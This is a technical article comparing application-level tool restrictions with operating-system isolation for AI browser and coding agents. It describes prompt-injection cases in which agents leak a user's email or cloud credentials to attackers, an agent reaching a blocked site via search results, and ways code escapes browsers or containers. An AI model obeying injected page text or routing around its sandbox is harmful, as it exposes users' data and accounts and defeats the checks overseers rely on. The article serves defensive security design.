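# Tool-level sandboxes and operating-system isolation for AI browser agents: what each leaves uncovered

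## Where an agent's browser can be restricted

A browser agent is a program in which a language model operates a web browser on a person's behalf. Given a task in ordinary language, the model reads pages, follows links, fills in forms and presses buttons until the task is done. OpenAI's Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome are examples. Such an agent reads pages written by strangers while using its user's accounts, so the people who deploy it usually want to limit what it can do. They can set these limits at the tool level or in the operating system.

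An agent's browser can be restricted by the application around the model or by the operating system. In a *tool-level sandbox*, application code limits which tools the agent may call, with which arguments and on which sites. In *operating-system isolation*, the kernel (the core of the operating system) limits the files, network connections, system calls and other processes that a running program can reach. People call both of these "the sandbox", which causes trouble. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, a guide for users of Anthropic's coding agent, says the most common mistake is assuming that the built-in sandbox restricts everything.

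For example, a small agent might have three tools: *open* loads a web address, *click* presses an element on the page, and *fill* types text into a field. Its developer has given the application an allowlist (a list of permitted destinations, with all others refused) containing one online shop and one discussion forum. The browser is already logged in to the shop, which has the user's home address and payment card on file. The user asks the agent to find out which kettle the forum's members recommend and add it to the basket without buying it.

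### One tool call from end to end

A tool call starts as text. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which the agent captures the state of the current tab, asks the model for the next action from a fixed set, carries out the action in the browser, and repeats. In this example, the model outputs the tool name *open* with the forum's address as its argument, and the call has had no effect outside the model yet. The model could have declined to produce it. Developers train models to decline harmful calls, but training doesn't guarantee refusal, and *prompt injection* can undermine it. Prompt injection is text in the content an agent reads that the agent follows as if it were an instruction from its user. A forum post from the previous turn is in the same input as the user's request, and a stranger may have written it to cause the next call. Such text need not look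 like an attack. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* gives the example of odd instructions in a software project's README file that influence what the agent does.

The application receives the call next. It compares the tool and the address with its rules, and it may ask the user for approval. If it refuses the call, the browser never receives the instruction, so the call has no effect. However, the application can judge an action only from the contents of the call, and a click call contains little information about what the click will do. Meng and colleagues point out that the same click can read an email or delete it, depending on what is under the pointer. In preliminary tests with Browser Use, an open-source agent, they blocked direct navigation to Hacker News, but the agent searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result. An application that checks only the *open* tool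 therefore misses navigation by click, so the shopping agent's developer also has to check where each click leads.

An approved call goes to the automation library, which turns it into commands for the browser. Playwright is a common one, and its makers also supply Playwright MCP, a server that offers the library's functions to a model as tools. The server can keep lists of allowed and blocked origins. An *origin* is the scheme, host and port of a web address, which browsers use to separate one site's data from another's. The lists help against mistakes by stopping the browser from requesting an origin that isn't allowed, but Playwright's *Configuration* calls them "convenience defenses" and says that people can deliberately work around them. They also don't cover redirects, so a permitted site can send the browser to an address that the server hasn't checked.

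When the browser fetches a page, a low-privilege process called a *renderer* parses the content and runs its scripts. The browser applies the same-origin policy, which stops a script from one origin reading another origin's data. This keeps the forum's scripts out of the shop account, but not the agent, which reads both pages much as the user would and can carry text from one to the other. *Mind the Web* (2025) describes such agents as having cross-origin privileges that bypass the policy entirely. A browser can also be built to restrict the agent. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) found frequent violations in current agentic browsers and added enforcement to BrowserOS, an open-source one. On the paper's own benchmark, the violation rate fell to zero and running time rose by 2 to 6 percent. Meng and colleagues built a Chrome extension that intercepts the HTTP requests the browser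 sends to a site's server and compares each one with a policy, such as a rule that permits a purchase only below fifty dollars.

The operating system's kernel can restrict an agent's browser because a program must make a system call to open a file, start another program or connect to a remote machine, and the kernel grants or refuses each call. A refusal applies to any code inside the browser, so it can keep the browser away from the user's documents or saved keys. How much the kernel refuses depends on its configuration, and the default is usually permissive. According to *Mind the Web*, agents that run locally in a clean browser typically have the same file access as an ordinary program on that machine.

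Traffic leaving the machine may be subject to *egress control*, in which something outside the sending process, often a proxy or a firewall, limits outgoing connections. It can stop the browser from reaching an unlisted host at all. It normally cannot read requests, because web traffic is encrypted. Anthropic notes that a proxy can inspect or change the contents of an encrypted connection only if its operator sets it up to decrypt them. Without decryption, the proxy can tell that the browser is talking to the shop, but not whether it is requesting the kettle's product page or ordering the kettle.

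The shop's own server is the last place where a request can be blocked. It might ask for the password again or decline the payment. Blocking the request there prevents the *side effect*, the lasting change outside the agent's machine. By default, however, the server will usually accept the request, because it arrives with the user's session attached and looks like the user's own. Security researchers call this *ambient authority*, the power an agent has because of where it runs, without anyone having granted it for the task. The user asked only for a kettle to be put in the basket, but the session also allows the agent to buy it, change the delivery address and read years of past orders. Meng and colleagues analyse an attack on OpenAI's Operator agent that combined prompt injection with ambient authority and needed no flaw in the browser. The user asked the agent to look into an issue on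 the code-hosting site GitHub. Text in that public issue led the agent to collect the user's private email address from a logged-in Hacker News account and send it to a domain the attacker controlled.

### What has to hold for each layer to work

Operators most often isolate a process in a container or a virtual machine. A *container* is a group of processes that has its own view of files and network but shares the host's kernel. A *virtual machine* is a simulated computer with its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor separates it from the host.

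| Layer | What enforces it | What one has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-level sandbox | Application code, before a tool runs | That the application has no exploitable flaw, that every action passes through it, and that a call's text reveals its effect |
| Operating-system isolation of a process | The kernel, while the process runs | The kernel, and the list of files and hosts left open to the process |
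| Container | The host's kernel | The same kernel, and whatever host directories the operator has shared with the container |
| Virtual machine | The hypervisor | The hypervisor and the code that simulates the machine's devices |

The trust in the first row can fail for reasons unrelated to the model. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-9611* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, versions of Playwright MCP before 0.0.40 did not validate where incoming connections came from. An attacker could therefore use a victim's browser to send requests to the server on the same machine and invoke its tools. A check between the model and that server would not have applied, since the requests did not come from the model. The extension that Meng and colleagues built depends on a different assumption, a "standard, trusted browser runtime", so it is not designed to handle a page that has taken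 over the browser.

The remaining rows differ in which kernel receives the agent's system calls. *Isolation Levels*, by METR, a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do, explains the differences. In an ordinary container, the calls reach the host machine's own kernel. Under gVisor, a hardened way of running containers, they reach a substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program. In a microVM, a stripped-down virtual machine, they reach a kernel that belongs to that virtual machine alone. Code can therefore escape an ordinary container through a flaw in the host's kernel, while code that takes over a virtual machine's kernel must still get past the hypervisor to reach the host. Virtual machines are not always the safest choice, however. Anthropic rates both gVisor and virtual machines as excellent when correctly set up, and adds that a virtual machine is only as good as its hypervisor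 and device simulation.

### Code that makes no tool calls

The application can check an agent's requests, and the operating system's kernel can constrain its processes. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains the difference for shell commands in Claude Code, a coding agent. Before a command runs, Claude Code checks whether to permit it, based on the command's text and, in one mode, also on a classifier's judgment. The operating system restricts the process while it runs, so the limits hold even when a permitted command does more than its name suggests.

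A browser does more than carry out an agent's tool calls. When the shopping agent calls *open* with the forum's address, the application checks and approves that one call. The browser then runs the page's scripts, which other people wrote, for as long as the tab stays open. These scripts load images, contact servers and rewrite the page without any further tool calls.

Normally the browser keeps those scripts within bounds. But the *browser engine*, the code that parses pages, runs their scripts and draws them, has flaws, and some of them let a page run an attacker's code inside a browser process. That code makes system calls directly, without using *open*, *click* or *fill*, so the application's rules don't apply to it, however strict they are. The flaw may be a *zero-day*, for which no patch is available yet, or an *N-day*, which the vendor has patched but which remains wherever the update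 is missing. Playwright's developers advise against using their tool on untrusted web content at all, and Playwright's *Networking and Security* warns that such content can escape the browser and execute code on the user's machine. The attacker's code can still be blocked by the *browser's own sandbox*, the operating-system restrictions that a browser places on its renderers, and after that by any isolation the operator has put around the whole browser.

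Operating-system isolation, in turn, can't control what an agent does on a permitted site. At the kernel level, a click on "add to basket" and a click on "buy now" both result in encrypted data going to a permitted host. METR tells users of its testing platform that isolation bounds "where the agent can go, not what it does", and recommends that a person also review the agent's tool calls in high-risk runs.

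### Tooling, host and network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has to run agents that may try to break out of their sandboxes. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* classifies ways to contain them along three axes. *Tooling* restricts which tools a model can use and whether it can execute code. *Host* isolation prevents the model from escaping to or compromising the machine that runs the sandbox. *Network* isolation controls which external systems the model can interact with, including the internet.

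The shopping agent's three tools and two-site allowlist are both tooling settings. They don't determine whether the browser runs in a virtual machine or under the user's own account, with access to private files such as tax returns, or whether the machine can reach only two hosts or the whole internet. Someone has to decide each of those separately, and it is easy to assume this has been done when it hasn't.

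By default, Inspect, the testing framework that AISI publishes, generates a container configuration that turns the network off. A developer who supplies a custom configuration replaces the generated one, including the network setting. As AISI's *Sandboxing* explains, Docker, the underlying container software, then allows outbound internet access by default. The container is still as isolated from the host as before.

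Turning off a container's network may not cut off all of an agent's tools. In Inspect, a tool's code runs in the main process, outside the container, and only the work it delegates runs inside, so a web search tool still works with the container's network off. METR has the same issue with tools that a model's provider runs on its own servers. The sandbox's network rules don't apply there, so METR tells users to treat enabling such a tool as granting network access. Conversely, METR's platform can keep strict network rules without a separate kernel. With special permission, a job that needs a graphics processor can run under those rules in an ordinary container on the machine's own kernel.

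For browser agents, the most important case is a strict sandbox that doesn't cover the browser. Claude Code's operating-system sandbox confines shell commands and the programs they start. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* states that when Claude instead opens applications and controls the screen, it works on the user's actual desktop, with a permission prompt for each application and no isolated environment. An operator could therefore truthfully report that the sandbox is on even though the browser is running unisolated on the user's desktop.

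Layers of isolation can also interfere with each other. The sandbox built into Chromium, the open-source browser underneath Chrome, needs a kernel feature that one of METR's microVM types lacks, so it fails there. METR advises running such tasks on gVisor instead. An operator who switched off Chromium's sandbox to get the browser started would keep the virtual machine's boundary but lose the one between a web page and the rest of the browser.

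### Three failures

The kettle errand could go wrong in three quite different ways.

- **A page takes over the browser.** The agent opens a forum page that carries code for a flaw in the browser engine, and the attacker's code begins to run on the user's machine.
- **The agent places an unwanted order.** A forum post may have misled it, or the model may have misread the task. Either way it uses the permitted *click* tool, on the permitted shop, to buy the kettle.
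- **Private data leaves through an allowed site.** The agent copies the user's home address out of the shop account and posts it on the forum, where anyone can read it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports a real leak of this type, in which a user's files left through a domain on the allowlist while the sandbox worked as designed.

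## The case for restricting the tools

In the last two of those failures, the unwanted order and the leaked address, all the software works as designed. People who favor enforcing limits in the application expect most of the damage from browser agents to happen this way, when an agent misreads its task or is misled by a page and does harm with its ordinary tools. A check can refuse such an action only if it has information about the action, the site and the user's request. The kernel has none of this, since it handles only encrypted traffic to the shop.

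Google's browser developers rank the threats similarly. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, names prompt injection through web content as the main new threat to all agentic browsers. Such attacks don't take much skill. According to PPC Land's *Chrome auto browse lets AI agents book travel and fill forms alone*, researchers at Meta found that simple handwritten injections partially succeeded in up to 86 percent of cases. The ranking is still a judgment, because a partial success is less than a completed theft and the benchmark doesn't measure how often real users encounter such attacks.

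Vardanyan (2025), the founder of a company that makes a browser agent, takes the argument furthest in *Building Browser Agents*. He argues that no security decision should rest on the model, because it can't reliably distinguish its user's commands from commands planted in a page. In his view, a defence that fails one time in a hundred is too weak for an agent logged in to its user's bank and email. He also distrusts two common remedies. Users who get many permission requests learn to approve them without reading, and the hostile text that fools an agent can also fool a classifier that scans pages for attacks. He concludes that developers should stop building general browsing agents and instead build specialised ones, with ordinary program code enforcing their limits.

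### Removing tools, checking arguments, limiting sites

The simplest way to restrict an agent is to leave out a tool. Vardanyan describes an "assistant agent" that can read a page and explain it but has no tool for clicking, typing or opening tabs. If the shopping agent's developer removed *click* and *fill*, the agent could still read the forum thread and name the kettle, but the user would have to add it to the basket. Vardanyan believes most safe production use of browser agents today follows this pattern, though he gives no count.

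A developer who keeps a tool can check its arguments instead. This works best when the agent picks elements from a text outline of the page. Browsers produce such an outline, the *accessibility tree*, for screen readers, and it gives each button a role and usually a label. Vardanyan's application numbers the elements, so the model specifies element 10 instead of a point on the screen. The application can then look up the label and, if it contains a word such as "refund", "delete" or "transfer", refuse the click unless the user confirms. It also records which version of the outline the model was given and rejects the click if the version has changed, since a button that was labeled "Cancel" may now be labeled "Delete".

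Rules like these are easy to read and audit, but a list of words is a poor way to identify harmful actions. A button labelled "Buy now", for example, contains none of the words above. The website's owner chooses the labels and can write them in any language, and Vardanyan reports that well-known form builders leave some buttons unlabelled. Agents often fall back on the keyboard when a click fails, pressing Tab to reach an element and Enter to activate it, so a check attached only to *click* would miss those actions. The rule also relies on a confirmation prompt, a remedy Vardanyan distrusts, although a rare prompt before a deletion is probably harder to ignore than a constant stream of them.

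Vardanyan would also confine each agent to the few sites its job requires. An agent that copies customer records into Salesforce, a sales database, should have access only to Salesforce and the source of the records. His "research agents" can navigate among listed sites, often with typing restricted to search bars, and can't press anything labelled "send" or "post". His "data entry agents" fill in particular forms and often can't leave the site. The kettle errand would then need two agents, one for the forum and one for the shop, and only the name of the kettle would have to pass between them. An injected post could still change that name, but the agent that read the post would have no access to the payment card.

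His claim that a list of permitted sites also stops an agent from sending data to outsiders, whatever instructions it has read, is too strong, because Anthropic reported a leak through a permitted domain. His suggestion to limit what the agent can read is safer. If a recruiting agent needs LinkedIn but not the user's private messages, the application can delete the inbox from the page outline before the model receives it, so the model can't leak those messages. This depends on the application recognising the inbox, so a redesign of the site could expose the messages again without anyone noticing.

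Vardanyan's measurements don't test these limits. His agent completed 45 of the 53 challenges in WebGames, a benchmark of browser tasks, while the best agent tested by the benchmark's makers completed about half. His other figures concern cost and speed. He bases his security argument on published attacks against other companies' products and on his experience of running an agent for a year, and he doesn't report how many attacks were tried or stopped.

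### Separating reading from acting

Developers have long tried to make browsing safer by letting a model read without letting it act. In 2021 OpenAI trained WebGPT, a research model that answered questions using a text-only browser. It could send queries to the Bing search engine and follow links already on pages, but it couldn't fill in forms. Its developers therefore considered the risk of side effects very low, but added that a capable enough system might find ways to gain more privileges. When OpenAI announced a browsing plugin for ChatGPT in 2023, it limited the plugin to GET requests, the kind a browser normally uses to fetch a page, which excluded transactions such as form submissions. OpenAI said the limit reduced some safety risks but didn't eliminate them. Fetching a page can still leak private data, because the request sends the page's address to the server and the address can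 contain that data.

Google's agent for Chrome has to act on pages as well as read them. Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026) reported its launch in January 2026 under the name "auto browse". Parker had described the security design a month earlier. Its central part, Agent Origin Sets, gives each task two lists of origins. The agent may read content from *read-only* origins, and on *read-writable* origins it may also click and type. If a page embeds a frame, such as an advertisement, from an origin on neither list, the browser doesn't pass the frame's content to the model. A *gating function* checks whether each origin the model proposes is relevant to the task. Google keeps web content away from this function, so an attacker can't address it directly through a page.

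For the kettle errand, the forum would be read-only, while the agent could both read and act in the shop. If a forum post contained an instruction to publish the user's home address in the thread, the agent couldn't follow it, because it couldn't type there. But the lists wouldn't block an instruction to order the kettle at once, because the errand requires clicks in the shop.

The lists also wouldn't stop the agent from putting the home address into a URL and opening it. Chrome therefore has a fixed rule that allows a URL written by the model only if it is known and public. A model-based check vets new origins, whether the agent chooses to go there or a page sends the tab there.

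For actions on permitted sites, Chrome relies on the *User Alignment Critic*, a second model built with Gemini. It reviews each action the planning model proposes and rejects any that don't serve the user's stated goal. It receives metadata about the action but no unfiltered web content. After a rejection, the planning model must revise its plan, and after repeated failures it can hand control back to the user. The critic should reject the kettle order, since the user asked only for a kettle in the basket.

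Part of Vardanyan's objection to classifiers doesn't apply to the critic, because the attacker's text doesn't reach it directly. But its verdict is still a model's judgment, and it has less context than the model it supervises. Suppose a forum post misstates which kettle the members prefer. Adding the wrong kettle to the basket fits the user's request, so a critic that can't read the thread has no basis for rejecting it.

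Chrome also asks the user before the agent visits a site on a list of sensitive ones, such as banks, and before it signs in with a saved password, which the model never receives. Parker says the agent "will try to pause" before a purchase or a message, so a pause isn't guaranteed. Google tests these defences with automated attacks, but Parker publishes no success rates.

### What Chrome has shipped

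Parker writes that Google's first version tracked only the read-writable origins, because it was hard to balance security and friction before seeing real tasks. With a single list, the browser can't let the agent read a site without also letting it write there. If the forum is on the list, the agent may type there too, and could leak the home address in a way that the two-list design prevents.

In the published source code (Chromium, 2025), the browser runs a check whenever a tab under the agent's control is about to load a new page. It looks first at the employer's policy, if there is one, and then at a list of allowed and blocked sites. If either explicitly allows or blocks the site, the browser follows that decision and skips the remaining checks, so a user whose company explicitly allows a bank's site doesn't see the prompt for sensitive sites. Otherwise, the browser allows moves within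 the same origin. For any other move, it checks whether the destination is sensitive and, if so, asks the user. It lets the agent continue to a non-sensitive site if the agent has already used that site or has received instructions from Google's server to use it.

Chromium's default settings turn the gate on but turn off confirmation of new origins, so a site that is neither sensitive nor already known simply loads. Comments in Chromium also describe a trial mode, in which the browser queries the server about a new origin, logs the answer and lets the agent continue whatever the answer is. Under the default settings, the gate does much less than Parker's description of the full design suggests. But the defaults don't show what happens on an ordinary user's machine, because Google can override such settings remotely and its servers may vet an action before the browser receives it.

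The more recent evidence leaves it unclear whether Chrome now enforces a separate list of read-only origins. The information Chromium attaches to a task includes a list of writable origins, which fits the simpler version. In *Future Mode Part 2*, Berschadski (August 2026) told business customers that Chrome confines the agent to origins strictly relevant to its task and that the critic vets proposed actions, but he didn't mention a read-only list.

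Even the full design would depend on origins being the right unit. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studies WebMCP, a draft web standard that lets a page offer its own tools to an agent. A shop's page might offer an "add to basket" tool, for instance, so that the agent doesn't have to find the button. But the shop's own code, its advertising scripts and its analytics scripts all run in the page under the shop's origin. Under the draft, any of them can register a tool or replace one that the shop registered. A tool labelled read-only can also send data out when the agent calls it.

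Lee and colleagues built a browser mechanism that gives each script a credential for the tools it registers. In their tests, it cut the success rate of attacks that replaced or revoked another script's tools from 100 percent to zero. It couldn't distinguish a trustworthy script from an untrustworthy one with the same origin, because both receive valid credentials. A rule that lets the agent act on the shop's origin has the same weakness, since it allows everything the shop loads.

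### Withdrawing authority when a subtask ends

All the limits so far could stay fixed for a whole task, but the access an agent needs changes during the task. The agent needs the shop's basket for perhaps a minute, and if it still has that access when it goes back to the forum, a hostile post there can get the agent to misuse it. In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) studies this problem in coding agents and calls the leftover access lingering authority.

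His remedy is a program called PORTICO, which sits between the model and its tools. Someone writes a *task contract* that names the resources the agent may use from the start, the ones it may request later, the ones it may never use, and the events that end a temporary grant. In his running example, the agent has to pass a timeout setting from one source file to another. It starts with access to the first file and its tests. When it requests the second file, PORTICO finds a matching rule in the contract and issues *handles*, references that work only for that file, that type of access and that grant. When the tests pass, PORTICO cancels the handles. The agent may retain the file's name, but it can no longer open the file. PORTICO refuses every request for an unrelated packaging note because the contract doesn't cover it.

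An operation goes ahead only if no global rule forbids it, the current phase of the task allows it, and either the starting contract or a live grant covers it. From the first turn after a grant ends, the agent must no longer be able to carry out operations that depended on it. Granting the same operation again requires a new event from a trusted source, such as a person's approval or the start of a new phase of the task. The model can't extend or end a grant by writing that it has finished, because an injected instruction could make it write that.

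Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with looser arrangements, mainly using the open model Qwen3-Coder 30B. Seventeen scenarios placed tempting but forbidden resources within the agent's reach, and another 37 tasks often needed resources beyond the starting set. He ran each five times.

| Arrangement | Runs with a forbidden effect (first group) | Tasks completed (second group) |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | 100% | 97% |
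| Fixed allowlist | 82% | 97% |
| Coarse sandbox | 86% | 97% |
| PORTICO, starting resources only | 0% | 21% |
| PORTICO with temporary grants | 0% | 87% |

The coarse sandbox confined the agent to its workspace, blocked sensitive paths and restricted processes and outgoing connections. It still allowed forbidden effects in most runs, because it had no way to tell which of two reachable files the task required. This result supports application policy, but the comparison overstates PORTICO's advantage. The contract that PORTICO enforced was also the standard for scoring violations, so its zero violations show that the program followed its contract but are little evidence of whether people can write good ones. An operating system can also hide a particular file if somebody specifies which one, but nobody had done so for the sandbox in this test. A purchase on a website is a better example of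 the need for application policy, since no list of files or hosts could describe it.

The test of withdrawal is cleaner. Santos-Grueiro built a version of PORTICO that issued the same grants at the same moments but never cancelled them. Both versions completed all ten runs and made the same decisions until PORTICO cancelled the grant. When the agent then tried to reread the file, PORTICO refused all ten attempts and the other version allowed all ten. In six further cases, a model received a hostile instruction to reuse an old handle to change a file, alter the version-control data or contact a server. PORTICO blocked all six attempts, and the other version allowed them all. Santos-Grueiro scored these against a separate file that PORTICO couldn't read, so the result isn't circular in the way the zeros in the table are. Because he set up the attempts deliberately, they show that cancellation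 works but can't be used to estimate how often an agent would misuse old access.

Another test compared showing the model options it couldn't currently use with hiding them. Showing them didn't lead to any forbidden effects, because PORTICO still checked each operation before carrying it out. In one set of tasks, the model made 84 futile attempts with the longer menu and 67 with the shorter one, but in another set it made fewer with the longer menu. The protection therefore comes from checking each operation, and the benefit of a shorter menu is uncertain.

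The agent completed fewer tasks when its grants could be withdrawn. On the second group of tasks, it completed 161 of 185 runs under PORTICO and 180 under the fixed allowlist. In a supplementary set using real software projects, it succeeded in 31 of 42 cases with withdrawal and all 42 without. Some grants ended too early, and sometimes the model didn't ask for a new one. A user may prefer an unfinished task to an unwanted change, but an operator whose agent keeps stopping will be tempted to write broader contracts.

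Santos-Grueiro didn't test browser tools. The shopping agent could use the same scheme, losing access to the basket once the kettle is in it, but it is harder to establish when a web subtask has ended. PORTICO can run a software test itself, but to learn that the basket contains the kettle, it would have to rely on the shop's page or server. It would also need the user's judgment or another model's to confirm that this is the right kettle.

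### When these limits hold

A tool-level sandbox works only if every route to an effect passes through its check. Santos-Grueiro states this assumption explicitly and excludes shell commands, network connections and file access that bypass PORTICO. If the agent can run several operations at once, the program also has to check a handle again just before the effect, or an approved operation may finish after its grant has ended. In a browser, an agent can make the same purchase through a click, a key press, a script or a tool that the page supplies. Chrome's gate covers the pages that a tab loads, but a script already on a page can contact a server without loading a new page. Some developers therefore check the browser's outgoing requests instead of the agent's clicks, as Meng and colleagues did.

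The checker's code and its description of the task also have to be correct. PORTICO depends on a catalogue that translates each tool call into the resource it touches and its effect. If the catalogue describes a purchase as a harmless click, PORTICO will permit the purchase while following its rules exactly. Santos-Grueiro tested the effect of changing a contract. When the contract granted too little, legitimate work stopped, and when it contained a wrong grant, PORTICO enforced that too. He didn't measure how long contracts take to write or whether two people would write the same one. For coding tasks, much of a contract can come from a project's existing rules about protected files and tests. A general browser agent receives a new task in ordinary language each time, so either the user writes the policy or a model has to infer it, as in Chrome.

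Finally, these restrictions depend on the browser working as specified. An application can prevent a click on "buy now" only if the browser never clicks without a command, and an origin list works only if the browser reports origins correctly. Santos-Grueiro excludes a compromised runtime or kernel and a sandbox bypass from his threat model, and treats process isolation and the browser's own sandbox as separate protections that an operator still needs. If a hostile page uses an engine flaw to take over part of the browser, its code can act without a handle, an approved origin or a tool call.

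## The case for isolating the processes

The main argument for putting the boundary in the operating system is that only something outside the browser can block code that has taken the browser over. An application's checks run alongside the software they limit. If the attacker's code runs with the user's full rights, it can bypass those checks and may be able to edit the application's settings or shut the application down. But it still needs system calls to open files and network connections, and the kernel can block those calls no matter who wrote the code.

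NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* (January 2026) argues for isolating coding agents at the operating-system level. It comes from the company's AI Red Team, which attacks systems to find weaknesses. An application can inspect a tool call before it runs, but if the call starts another program, the application can't see or control what that program does. Attackers exploit this by using an approved tool to reach a restricted one. Operating-system limits cover every process in the sandbox, however it started.

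Geiger (2026) reaches a similar position in *Layered sandboxing for AI agents*, an article for the software company Red Hat, by starting from what an agent needs for ordinary work. A coding agent has to run commands, read and write files, and connect to the network, and a program that an attacker has taken over can do the same things. An operator can therefore plan as if the agent were already compromised.

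The most striking evidence against application checks comes from tests of lists of forbidden shell commands. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers, including one on ShellSieve, a program that uses a language model to look for ways around such lists and then tries them in a sandbox. ShellSieve's developers tested 1,709 lists from GitHub and found between 69.0 and 98.6 percent of them fragile, depending on the type of bypass. The result applies less directly to browser agents. A shell offers many ways to do the same thing, and a list of forbidden commands permits everything its author forgot. The shopping agent has three tools and an allowlist, so an attacker has fewer alternatives unless a flaw in the browser engine lets the page run its own code.

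Anthropic reports that in a February 2026 exercise, one of its researchers tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt asked the agent to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 repetitions. Because the instructions came from the user, a classifier that looks for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file access and outgoing connections would have stopped the agent from sending the credentials. The exercise is strong evidence against relying on the model's judgment, but it didn't test fixed application rules like those Vardanyan proposes.

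Isolation can also reduce the number of permission requests users see. Vardanyan warned that users learn to approve these without reading them, and Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approved about 93 percent. After the company added an operating-system sandbox in which the agent could work largely without asking, requests fell by 84 percent. Anthropic gives no comparable figure for attacks stopped.

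Nobody has directly measured whether isolation or application policy stops more attacks. Rashidi found that researchers almost never compare the two on a shared benchmark. He also found no isolation paper that tested its own defence with the kind of search that ShellSieve ran against command lists.

### What each mechanism removes

Operators usually combine several mechanisms, and each still requires them to trust something. Suppose the shopping agent's browser runs on a Linux machine and a malicious forum page has taken over the browser.

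*Namespaces* limit what the attacker's code can see. The kernel gives a group of processes its own list of running programs, its own network stack and its own table of mounted file systems, so the code can't list the user's other programs or open a folder that nobody mounted for it. If several agents share a machine, separate network namespaces hide each agent's connections from the others, as NVIDIA's *What is the best way to isolate parallel AI agents* (2026) explains. Another kind of namespace maps accounts inside a container to different accounts on the host. vCluster's product page *Agentic Security* describes containers in which the administrator account, called root, corresponds to an unprivileged user on the host.

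The operator still has to trust the kernel to keep these views apart. According to Zed's *Sandboxing*, part of the manual for a code editor with a built-in agent, attackers have also used namespaces in various ways, and Ubuntu has restricted ordinary users' access to them since version 23.10.

A *system-call filter* limits which system calls a process can make to the kernel, and so reduces the amount of kernel code that an attacker can reach. NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, OpenShell, uses Linux's filter, seccomp, to block calls including those that programs use to gain higher privileges. The filter is attached to the process rather than the container, so NVIDIA expects it to remain active even if the process escapes the container. However, a browser needs many system calls to work, and the operator has to trust the kernel's handling of every call that the filter permits.

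Seccomp can't restrict a process to particular files, so OpenShell adds Landlock, a Linux feature that confines a process to listed directories. OpenShell offers two modes (NVIDIA, 2026). In the strict mode, the sandbox fails if the host's kernel lacks the required version of Landlock. In the "best effort" mode, it uses the highest version the kernel supports, so the protection may differ between machines. Zed's editor has a similar weakness on Linux, where it may run a command without the sandbox and show a warning if its sandboxing program is missing or can't run.

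A *read-only file system* prevents lasting changes, such as the attacker's code replacing one of the user's programs or planting a new one to run at the next login. The code can still read any files visible to it. Under Zed's default settings, for example, terminal commands can read most of the disk but write only to open projects and a temporary area. A browser also needs a writable area for its profile and downloads, so the operator has to trust that no program outside the sandbox will later run a harmful file from there.

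When the browser runs under a separate user account, the kernel's ordinary file permissions let it open only those of the user's documents that are available to other accounts. OpenShell does not create sandboxes that run as root, and it leaves out programs that would run with a different user's rights. The operator has to trust the permissions on every file the browser can see, and any program on the machine that accepts requests from other accounts. Zed blocks sandboxed commands from opening some local connections because some programs at the other end could run commands outside the sandbox.

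*Egress control* restricts which network destinations a process can reach. On macOS and Linux, Zed sends permitted connections through a proxy that allows only approved hosts, and programs that don't use the proxy may fail to connect. In the Linux environment on Windows, Zed can only allow all network access or none. NVIDIA also advises operators to limit which servers can look up internet addresses, because a lookup can carry data out. Operators must still trust the list of hosts and the software that enforces it. Anthropic reports that the hypervisors, system-call filters and gVisor in its products have been dependable, but that the proxy it wrote itself failed.

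gVisor protects the host's kernel from direct contact with the attacker's code. Because its substitute kernel, known as a *user-space kernel*, handles the browser's system calls, a flaw in the way Linux handles one of them is much harder to reach. The operator has to trust gVisor's code and the smaller set of calls that gVisor itself makes to the host. Anthropic uses gVisor on its servers to run code for users of its chat service. NVIDIA considers gVisor better than a fully shared kernel but potentially weaker than full virtualization, though it gives no test results for this ranking.

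A virtual machine adds a further barrier, since an attacker who takes over its kernel still has to get past the hypervisor. The operator has to trust the hypervisor, the simulated devices and the disk image from which the machine starts. NVD's *CVE-2026-7574 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, reports that several versions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, started its virtual machine without verifying the contents of the image. A program already running under the user's account could alter the image and gain lasting control of the virtual machine.

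### NVIDIA's mandatory and recommended controls

NVIDIA's Red Team ranks its controls by the attacks it has seen succeed against coding agents. It regards prompt injection as the main threat.

| Control | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Allow outgoing connections only to known-good places | Mandatory | Prevents data theft and remote control of the machine |
| Block file writes outside the agent's workspace | Mandatory | Protects files that run automatically or determine where data goes |
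| Block changes to the agent's configuration files everywhere | Mandatory | These files can start programs outside the sandbox |
| Block file reads outside the workspace | Recommended | Hides secrets and information about the machine |
| Put the whole development program in the sandbox, including its helpers | Recommended | Many helpers otherwise run outside it |
| Give the sandbox its own kernel through virtualization | Recommended | Keeps a kernel flaw from exposing the host |
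| Ask the user again for every exception | Recommended | Prevents an attacker from reusing an earlier approval |
| Supply only the secrets the task needs | Recommended | Limits what a hijacked agent can use |
| Destroy and rebuild the sandbox regularly | Recommended | Prevents secrets and old code from accumulating |

NVIDIA wants the operating system to enforce these limits because coding agents routinely write and run new programs, and no application can list in advance what those programs will do. The Red Team says operating-system restrictions should make lists of forbidden commands redundant, but it would keep the lists as a backup in case someone misconfigures the sandbox.

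The guidance arranges permissions in tiers. A company first bans access to its most sensitive files, and no user can override the ban. The agent may then read and write freely in its workspace, apart from configuration files, and perform a few listed operations elsewhere. Anything else requires the user's approval each time. Zed, by contrast, lets users approve an exception for the rest of a conversation or permanently. NVIDIA objects to stored approvals because an approval given for a legitimate change to a startup file would also allow an attacker's later change to it.

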